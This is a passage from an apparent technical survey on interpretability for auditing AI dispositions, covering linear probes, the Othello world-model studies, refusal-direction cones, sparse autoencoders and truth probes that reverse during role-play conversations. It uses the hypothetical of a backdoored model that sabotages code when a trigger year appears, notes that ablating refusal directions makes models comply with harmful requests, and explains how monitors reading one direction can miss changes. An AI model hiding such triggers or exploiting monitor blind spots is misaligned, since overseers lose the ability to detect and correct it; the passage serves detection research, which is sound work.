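In the remaining kind, the activation contains the information, but no weighted sum of its components extracts it. The standard example is an exclusive-or condition on two features, as long as the model doesn't also store their product.

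Linear methods can miss features even when a model stores every feature as a direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear storage, where the activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear access, where a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers each feature. Suppose a model has m features, at most k of which are active on any input. A nonlinear decoder can recover every feature from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Linear probes can do so with a number proportional to k² log m, and Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need nearly that many.

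The difference comes from interference. When there are more features than dimensions, a probe for one feature also responds slightly to others. If 100 features are active and each shifts the reading by 0.05, the error is 5 when all the shifts point the same way, compared with a reading of 1 for the feature itself. If the shifts have random signs, the typical error is only 0.5. The theorem requires the probes to work for the worst combination of active features, so it doesn't rule out a good probe for one trait on ordinary text. But it means that a trait could have a direction that works for steering but gives poor readings, as some of Nadaf's function vectors did.

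### The Othello board

Later work overturned the best-known claim of a nonlinear encoding in a transformer, which came from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, yet 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%.

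Li and colleagues also checked that the nonlinear probes were reading the board from the model's activations rather than computing it themselves. On a network with random weights, these probes were wrong about 25% of the time, hardly better than linear ones. They then edited the model's activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Together, these results were strong evidence for a nonlinear encoding.

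A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same model for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than nonlinear probes had reached when the pieces were labelled black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures for the same change of labels.

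Describing a piece as black or white differs from describing it as "mine" or "yours" by an exclusive-or with whose turn it is. Let "mine" be +1 for a piece of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let the turn be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece's colour is then the product of the two, with +1 for black. A model can therefore encode "mine" linearly even though a linear probe can't read colour. A researcher who had never thought of "mine" and "yours" could still have found the encoding by sorting the positions by whose turn it was, because within each group "mine" always means the same colour.

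Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". After they changed the owner of a piece this way, the model made an average of 0.10 errors in predicting the legal moves, compared with 0.12 after the nonlinear edits and 2.72 with no edit. The nonlinear edits had worked well on a representation that turned out to be linear, so successful control through a nonlinear probe is not evidence that the representation is nonlinear.

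In studies of dispositions, the trait name a researcher starts with corresponds to the black-and-white labels. Someone looking for dishonesty might label statements as true or false, while the model represents whether a statement fits the character it is playing. These labels agree for an honest character but disagree for a liar, so a probe trained on text from both could fail for the same reason as the black-and-white probe.

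This lesson is awkward to apply to behaviours. A board square has few sensible labels, but a behaviour can be redescribed in endless ways, so a determined defender of linearity can always ask for one more description. If a claim of linearity has to name its concept, as Lee and colleagues require, then this model encodes the distinction between black and white nonlinearly and the distinction between "mine" and "yours" linearly, though the second fact is much more useful.

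### Refusal, from one direction to a cone

Among behavioural dispositions, researchers have studied the geometry of refusing harmful requests most closely. Arditi and colleagues (2024) suggested that a single direction, the contrastive direction between harmful and harmless requests, determines whether a model refuses. Removing it from the activations made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) started from this result.

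Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by adjusting a vector step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them while barely changing the answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference of averages or better. They also reduced the models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness by less.

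The researchers used the same search to look for several perpendicular vectors at once, such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. The researchers tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline was faster in smaller models.

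These directions may all work through a single one, since any vector partly aligned with the true refusal direction would cause some refusals when added. Removing a direction is a stricter test. If five perpendicular vectors are equally aligned with a direction u, each has a cosine of at most 0.45 with u, so removing one of them from an activation along u shortens it along u by at most a fifth. But later layers can complicate this. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers.

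They therefore searched for directions that pass a harder test, in which removing one direction barely changes the activations' cosine with the other at any layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once had a larger effect. This is fairly good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, although the researchers trained all the directions on the same target responses, which they had generated with the original single direction. They also measured independence only at the last token of harmful prompts.

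The result challenges the assumption that one vector is enough, but it isn't evidence of a nonlinear code. A five-dimensional cone lies in a five-dimensional linear subspace, and each of its members works as an ordinary steering vector. In the independence test, the researchers removed a direction that was independent of the difference of averages. The model then refused less often, but the activations' cosine with the difference of averages hardly moved. A monitor that read only the standard refusal direction at that token could therefore miss the change.

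Refusal is also easy to study because a harmful request is enough to trigger it. Researchers could collect thousands of requests that a model refuses and thousands that it answers, then test every candidate direction against the behaviour. They can't search this way for a disposition if they don't know what triggers it.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed why nonlinear tools are less helpful than they seem for finding what linear tools may miss.

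One study examined a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, in "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the next word should be "Anna". A simple algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Researchers look for the part of the network's activations that encodes the giver's position. They copy that part from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the position may not be encoded in individual coordinates, they first pass the activations through a reversible map, usually a rotation, which is linear.

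Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. They assumed, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. Roughly speaking, the map can then do all of the algorithm's computation itself by acting as a lookup table. It can identify the original inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the transplant, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer.

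The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one from data. In language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, their nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm for the name task, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, agreement for the largest model rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability at the task, and approached 100% only at the end. Linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, while unrestricted maps find any algorithm in any model, and there is no principled way to choose a restriction between the two.

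A nonlinear probe can appear to detect a disposition that the model doesn't have. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model sabotages code when the prompt mentions a certain year, and labels the probe's training prompts by whether they mention that year. The activations carry information about the prompt, including the year, so a probe could learn the rule and predict the labels perfectly even if the model never sabotages anything. A linear probe could do the same for a rule this simple, but a powerful nonlinear probe can do it for almost any rule. The probe's success would show only that the labels can be computed from the activations, as they can be from the prompt itself.

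One partial safeguard is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did, or better, on a similar model that lacks the behaviour. This guards against a probe that does the computation itself. However, the Othello probes passed the random-weights test, and the encoding was still linear. Another is to test on a different kind of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear maps failed, which suggests that the maps had memorised names rather than found a mechanism.

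Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw a similar conclusion from the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the match requires a contrived map, but they deny that such a match explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new circumstances. This standard suits dispositions well, but applying it to a conditional behaviour requires new inputs that meet the condition. An auditor who has those inputs could watch what the model does instead.

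### Evidence from pretrained language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable is a quantity that the model computes and then uses. A later revision, which cites work from 2026, keeps the statement. They knew about the Othello model and the onion codes, but neither involves a pretrained language model. They classed the circles of days and months as multidimensional linear features.

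Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, say there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and they cite several of the same studies. The disagreement is largely about what "linear" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* attributes the variety of hypotheses to different choices about which representations to treat as the same. Language models certainly contain nonlinear features if only a single line counts as linear, but if any linear subspace counts, the clear examples of nonlinear features come from other kinds of network.

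*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) has since reported that a nonlinear feature governs refusal in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. A linear version of the same method had almost no effect, which supports the claim. But the main experiments did not test the method on a network with random weights, so the flexible map may have created some of the structure rather than found it in the models. The result also doesn't rule out a linear encoding, because ordinary linear directions control refusal in these models too. In the Othello work, a nonlinear probe could be used to control the model even though the model also had a linear code.

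The shortage of known examples of nonlinear encoding is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems. Csordás and colleagues point out that the field has settled on methods that can find only linear structure, and discoveries made by other methods are hard to establish. Even so, when a linear method finds nothing, an auditor has little reason to suspect nonlinear encoding first. In the transformer cases where researchers have found the cause, they had used the wrong labels or too few directions.

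## What a sparse dictionary can and cannot recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions without labels, so it seems to avoid the two mistakes behind the Othello and circle results, which were wrong labels and too few directions. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from few features, and capturing a disposition may contribute almost nothing to that objective.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

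Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write an SAE in a form equivalent to

z = W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc

f = σ(z)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_dec from the activation h and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc. This gives each feature a score, a weighted sum like a linear probe's, and b_enc shifts each score by a constant. The function σ turns the resulting scores z into strengths f, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength, sums the results and adds b_dec back to get the reconstruction ĥ.

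Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f),

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the features, and λ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy.

The main designs differ in σ and S. A ReLU SAE keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and its L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature and usually penalises the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores, so it needs no penalty.

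*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the L1 penalty biases strengths downwards because a smaller strength lowers the penalty, even if the same features fire, and this can outweigh the extra error. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1, has true strength s and estimated strength f. The loss (s − f)² + λf is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 2, a strength of 5 shrinks to 4, and for any true strength below 1 the best value is zero. A weak tendency can therefore disappear even if the dictionary contains its direction.

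### Where a feature can fire

A feature's receptive field is the set of activations on which its strength is above zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that a feature can represent a concept cleanly only if its receptive field matches the region of activation space where the concept occurs. Choosing an encoder therefore means making an assumption about the shape of concepts.

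A ReLU feature fires wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space). The cut-off in a JumpReLU feature only shifts the hyperplane. Each of these features is in effect a linear probe trained without labels.

A TopK feature fires only if its score is positive and among the k largest, so its receptive field also depends on the other features' scores. If we ignore the constant terms, doubling the activation doubles every score and leaves their ranking unchanged. Whether the feature fires then depends only on the activation's direction, so its receptive field consists of one or more wedges that meet at the origin.

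Hindupur and colleagues also designed an alternative encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each SpaDE feature has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score is −c times the squared distance from the activation to the prototype, where c is a constant. A function called sparsemax then turns the scores into feature strengths. It subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, using the amount that makes the strengths add up to 1. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 4, then with c = 0.25 the scores are −0.25 and −1, and the strengths are 0.875 and 0.125. With c = 1, only the nearer prototype's feature fires.

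| Design | A feature fires when | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its score is above zero | those a plane can separate from the rest |
| JumpReLU | its score is above its own cut-off | those a plane can separate from the rest |
| TopK | its score is positive and among the k largest | those separated by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | its prototype is among the nearest | those separated by distance |

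The condition on dimensions arises because a TopK SAE activates the same number of features for every input. A concept needs about one feature for each independent way it varies, which could be six for one concept and 30 for another.

### Experiments on separability and dimension

To test the first assumption, Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin. Each cluster stood for a concept, and no straight line could separate the clusters nearest the origin from the others. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of the concept's cases that it catches (1 is perfect). The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a linearly separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on one that was not linearly separable. A feature that fired on the whole target cluster and on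 two others of the same size would score 0.5. TopK features did only moderately well on both clusters, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

A second experiment used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more features for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

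Similar differences appeared with real activations. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, some SpaDE features matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the best features for all ten image classes and perfect ones for four.

This is good evidence that the encoder affects what an SAE finds, but weaker evidence that SpaDE would find dispositions. Hindupur and colleagues did not test a large language model, and they built the toy data around the two properties that SpaDE was designed to handle. Their concepts were mutually exclusive, whereas a language model's activation combines many features, such as topic, language and tone, which all change its distance to a prototype. The assumption of equal dimension may also matter less for dispositions than the toy data suggest. The cones that control refusal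 had at most five dimensions, and TopK SAEs for language models often allow 50 or more active features. However, those features also have to cover everything else about the token.

### What features can do in combination

The ceiling of 0.5 applies to single features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when several ReLU features can pick out a concept together, if a case counts as detected only when all the chosen features fire. A single feature suffices if a plane separates the concept's cases from all others. With several features, it is enough that no other case lies inside the smallest convex region containing the concept's cases.

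The exclusive-or example, in which the model misbehaves when a and t differ, meets the weaker condition. One feature could fire when a + t is below 1 and another when it is above −1. Each fires at three of the four corners and is ambiguous on its own, but both fire together only when the model misbehaves. The condition fails for a behaviour that occurs when a coordinate is +5 or −5 but not when it is 0, because 0 lies between the two. An SAE can still represent this behaviour with one feature for each sign, but the auditor would have to notice that either feature signals the behaviour, although each misses half the cases.

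The theorem shows only that suitable features could exist, so Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs. For a synthetic concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. With TopK, one feature scored 0.441 and three scored 0.958. Combining features also helped with a concept that one plane could separate. In one ReLU SAE, the best feature scored only 0.475, but three together scored 0.996. A single feature may therefore score poorly because of what the SAE happened to learn, not because of the concept's shape.

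The gains were smaller on real data. Combining five ReLU features raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768 for pictures of tench, a fish, but combining three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590 for sentences from one-star reviews. Of 15 image and text concepts, 13 reached their best ReLU score with several features, but for 12 the best score overall came from a single TopK feature. This qualifies the claim of Hindupur and colleagues, since a ReLU dictionary may hold a concept that no single feature isolates. However, Zhang and colleagues chose which features to combine by ranking them against known labels, which an auditor without examples of the disposition could not do.

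SAEs can also fail when every feature is a simple direction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. In the same way, when feature directions overlap, the evidence for one feature depends on which others are present. The paper proves that for almost every dictionary, an encoder that computes a single weighted sum per feature cannot give the exact probability that the feature is present. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, whose features compete.

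Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, and none performed perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also rebuild the activation from smaller parts of their dictionary, matched the true features best but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. An auditor therefore can't infer from a low reconstruction error that the dictionary is complete.

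### Patterns too rare to earn a feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of sharing out dictionary entries. If patterns in the activations don't interfere with each other, the expected loss is the sum over all patterns of

p × L(n),

where p is the share of tokens on which the pattern occurs, and L(n) is the loss per occurrence when the pattern has n entries.

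Suppose one pattern occurs on 1 token in 100 and another on 1 in 100,000, and a dictionary entry for either reduces its loss per occurrence from 1 to 0.1. The entry for the common pattern lowers the average loss by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, while the entry for the rare pattern lowers it by 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009, a thousandth as much. Because the error is squared, the rare pattern would need to make about 32 times as large a contribution to the activation for its entry to lower the average loss by the same amount. Even a second entry for the common pattern that cut its remaining loss only from 0.1 to 0.099 would lower the average loss by 0.00001, slightly more than a first entry for the rare pattern.

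Michaud and colleagues show that when patterns are either present or absent, the best dictionary of N entries covers the N most common patterns. Enlarging the dictionary therefore adds rarer patterns, but slowly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes a very large SAE that had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller entities such as coffee shops or street intersections.

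Rarity also slows learning. The rare pattern in the example would still occur 5,000 times in 500 million tokens, but Vafaii and colleagues point out that the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. With plain gradient descent, the rare direction would take about 1,000 times as long to learn as the common one. Under simplifying assumptions, the Adam optimiser reduces this to about 32 times as long, the square root of 1,000. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. It detected the rarest quarter of features better than the alternatives on artificial data, with one dictionary entry for every true feature. When a dictionary has too few entries for every feature, rare patterns still have to compete with common ones for an entry.

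Muhamed and colleagues tried two other remedies. They started from an existing SAE for the model Gemma-2b and a sample of 9,200 tokens of physics text. They retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web corpus and continued training the SAE on them. Its features then covered more of the rare physics terms than those of an SAE trained further on the whole corpus. Their second remedy changes how training averages the loss. In place of the ordinary mean, it minimises

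(1/t) log(mean of e^(tL)),

which gives more weight to the tokens with the largest losses as t grows. Suppose a batch of 100,000 tokens has a loss of 0.1 on every token except one, where it is 1. Rebuilding that token as well as the rest would lower the ordinary mean by only 0.000009. With t = 20, it would lower the tilted loss from about 0.42 to 0.1.

Both remedies require the pattern to occur in the training text, and the first also requires the auditor to know what kind of text to collect. If a trigger never appears, p is zero, and a dictionary entry for whatever the trigger activates does not reduce the training loss, even when the SAE is trained on the backdoored model itself. The dictionary may still contain a useful direction if ordinary text also activates it, for example because the model uses the same direction when it processes buggy code.

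### What stays in the reconstruction error

Whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild remains in the error h − ĥ. In the toy example from the start, the activation (3, 7, 4) was 5 times v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the flattery direction, plus 5 times (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the dictionary lacks the second direction, the best fit using v alone has strength 7.4, which gives (4.44, 5.92, 0) and leaves an error of (−1.44, 1.08, 4). An auditor who reads only the features misses the second direction and overestimates flattery as 7.4 instead of 5, because the fit assigns part of the second direction's contribution to v.

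Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined these errors for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. On held-out tokens, it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They ruled out shrunken strengths as the main reason. This suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, so a disposition can have a direction in the model and still be absent from the dictionary.

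Larger dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, but their errors were mostly high on the same tokens as those of smaller ones. When the dictionary grew and the number of active features was fixed, the rest of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, and the features from this remainder were harder to interpret than those from the linearly predictable part. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size. The remainder does not necessarily consist of nonlinear features, because it also includes the encoder's mistakes about linear ones.

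### Curved concepts in many pieces

The usual reply to worries about curvature is that several linear features can together cover a curved concept. On the circle of weekdays, for example, seven features could each pick out one day, so the dictionary would contain the whole circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from a more compact solution they call capture, in which a small fixed group of features spans the subspace containing the curve and the same features fire everywhere on it. Tiling becomes shattering if different features fire on different parts of the curve with almost no overlap, and dilution if many redundant features overlap.

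Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a curved concept took many more features than the concept had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. If a model sabotages code when a prompt mentions 2027, an auditor might therefore see one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 2020s. Both look harmless, and neither represents 2027 specifically. Steering with one of them may not help either, because it pushes activations off the curve instead of along it, the researchers argue.

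Features that each cover part of the same curve need not point in similar directions, so comparing their directions did not reveal the groups. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features tend to fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the method depends on how the features fire on the available text, and Bhalla and colleagues call it unreliable because many features respond to several things.

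Tiling may also leave less room for rare patterns. Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs could keep lowering their loss by dividing a circle among dozens of features. Extra features stopped helping early on when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic. In a simulation where the loss on one very common curve fell slowly as it gained entries, a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million patterns. Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether this happens in real language models.

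### Missing features and misread features

An auditor who searches a dictionary for sabotage may find nothing because no feature responds to it. Sabotage may be too rare, its signal too faint, or the encoder too limited to detect it. The dictionary may also have relevant features under other names. People name features after the inputs that activate them most strongly, so a feature for subtle bugs would be called "buggy code", which is accurate but doesn't show that the model will insert bugs when a certain year appears.

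Feature names can be wrong even for much simpler concepts. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that detect a token's first letter in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The feature roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it stood for something closer to "a b near the start". A description of this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Features chosen with the help of labels can also be imprecise. Vafaii and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 77% over 113 classification tasks for the best single feature in a published SAE with 524,288 entries, and 79% for BeFOND.

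An auditor who has examples of the behaviour can check whether the dictionary has missed the disposition by fitting the same kind of probe to the activation h, the reconstruction ĥ and the error h − ĥ, and testing each probe on new examples. If the probes on h and the error work but the probe on ĥ does not, the dictionary has missed the disposition. The auditor can then use the probe on h directly, or train a new SAE on text in which the behaviour is common. If the probe on ĥ works, the features carry the information, and a second probe on their strengths can show which ones to reinterpret.

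## Directions whose meaning changes with context

A direction that an auditor labels correctly on the data used to fit it can still stand for something else later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) showed this for directions that separate true answers from false ones. Truth is not a disposition, but it is a good test case because researchers can check which answers are true at every turn more easily than they can check for flattery or malice.

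### The margin score

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote sets of yes/no questions, and in each set the true answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. Some sets were generic and covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's own identity. Other sets matched the topic of a particular conversation.

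The researchers gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them see how the model represented both the true and the false answer, whichever it would have chosen. They fitted a logistic probe to 90% of the generic questions and tested it on the rest.

To follow the probe over a conversation, they calculated a margin score:

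margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers to question q, and the sum runs over all questions in the set. In an invented example, the set has two questions. The true answer to "Can a language model sense a user's chakras?" is "no", and the true answer to "Are chakras invisible to medical scanners?" is "yes".

| Question | Before: true / false answer | Difference | After: true / false answer | Difference |
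|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing chakras | 2 / −1 | 3 | −1 / 1 | −2 |
| Medical scanners | 1 / −1 | 2 | 0.5 / 1.5 | −1 |

The margin falls from 5 before the conversation to −3 afterwards. On the second question, the true answer still scores above zero at the end, but the false answer scores higher.

The probe's score is w·h + b, so each difference equals w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the true and the false answer. The constant b cancels, and so does anything the conversation adds equally to both activations. A negative margin therefore means that the difference between the two activations has changed so that, on balance, it points against w. It can't come from a general shift that a new cut-off would correct.

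### Opposite day and the replayed conversations

In the first experiment, the researchers fitted the probe to questions with no earlier text. They then put the held-out questions after a three-turn exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives false answers to two sample questions. The margin shrank after the first turn and then became negative. A direction fitted to separate ethical from unethical answers also reversed, and both reversals appeared in a second model, Qwen3 14B. Gemma's accuracy on the generic questions also fell, from 99.0% without the exchange to 11.8% with it.

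Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had picked up which answer the model treated as appropriate. They refitted it to generic questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the answers by their truth in both cases. They also chose the layer where the probe worked best on held-out generic questions across all the contexts, including the conversations they were about to test. This gave the direction a good chance of still tracking truth in those conversations.

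They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some religious traditions) and ends by describing itself as a god. The table shows the share of questions Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
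|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The refitted probe's margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The original probe gave similar results, so the opposite-day examples did little to prevent the reversal. It is debatable whether "no" is the factual answer when someone asks a model if it has conscious experiences, but the factual answers to the chakras questions are less debatable.

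The reversal appeared at most layers where the probe could reliably distinguish true from false. It was somewhat weaker in Gemma 12B, and Gemma 4B showed little change. The number of conversations was small because each one needed its own set of questions.

### Roles, arguments and stories

Because Gemma had written neither of the replayed conversations, the researchers had it produce its own side of the consciousness conversation. They repeated the user's messages, changing them only where needed to fit Gemma's replies, and the margin reversed again.

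They also replayed a dialogue, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin moved back and forth as Gemma's part alternated between the two speakers. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions recovered substantially but stayed negative. The margin for generic questions fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

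Stories had much weaker effects. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma that gains consciousness produced a larger shift, but still a much smaller one than the conversation about consciousness did. Unusual subject matter alone therefore does not explain the reversal. It seems to matter whether the text presents the model as a speaker who holds the view.

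### Steering at different points

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering with a different direction, which they fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding it to the activations in an empty context pushed Gemma towards "yes" on both the consciousness and the chakras questions. Adding it after the chakras conversation pushed Gemma towards "no" on the chakras questions, but its effect after the consciousness conversation was much the same as in the empty context.

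Steering effects vary between questions even in a fixed prompt format, and in this experiment the typical effect also reversed in one conversation. An auditor can't assume that a vector tested on short prompts will work in long conversations, or that success in one long conversation will carry over to another. But the experiment does not show that the direction at the answer token influences what the model says, because that direction comes from a later position.

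### What this means for a trait direction

Suppose a researcher fits an honesty direction on short neutral prompts. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let r be +1 if the answer fits the role the model is playing and −1 if it doesn't. On the neutral prompts, the model plays an honest assistant, so r and t are always equal. The researcher might find a direction along which the projection of the model's activations equals 2r, and label it honesty.

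During a conversation like the one about chakras, the role changes so that false answers fit it. A true answer at the first turn and a false answer at the tenth both give a reading of 2. A monitor that raises an alarm when the reading falls below zero does not flag the false answer, because the reading's link to honesty has reversed. It would raise the alarm if the model returned to the truth. Steering along this direction at that point would make the model's answers fit the role better, and therefore make them less honest.

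Let c be +1 when the role calls for true answers and −1 when it calls for false ones. Then t = r × c, the same exclusive-or pattern as on the Othello board. If the model stores t as well as r and c, a linear probe can read it, but the researcher needs examples in which the role and the truth disagree to identify its direction.

A direction's reading can change while its meaning stays the same. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the activations throughout the story. The readings moved because the story changed, and each direction kept its meaning. To tell whether the content or the direction's meaning has changed, an auditor needs an independent measurement at each point, such as the model's ratings in that study or the true answers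 in the Gemma study. For a trait, the auditor would need to score the model's behaviour late in the conversation as well as at the start.

### What the probe was tracking

The reversal in Gemma has three possible explanations. The model may have come to represent the false claims as true. The probe may have followed the role the model was playing. Or the probe may never have measured truth, only something that correlated with truth in the training data.

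Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. The rapid alternation in the two-sided argument supports it, since we wouldn't expect a lasting change in what the model represents as true to reverse with each speaker. The weak effect of the stories also supports it. But these results don't show whether a separate record of the truth remained in the activations.

Evidence from other role-play experiments suggests that such a record often survives. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They took a truth reading for claims that the figure believed but that are now known to be false, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the reading for these claims by only 0.05, and the model stood by them only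 14% of the time when challenged. Prompts and examples in the context also produced only small shifts. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the reading for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, so a truth reading can move further when training changes the weights.

Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. They report similar results with the claims in the model's own reply. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoided this problem by collecting answers that three models, including Gemma 3 27B, gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put each model's false in-character answer and its ordinary true answer after the same character prompt. Many of the eight existing linear probes they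 tested failed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

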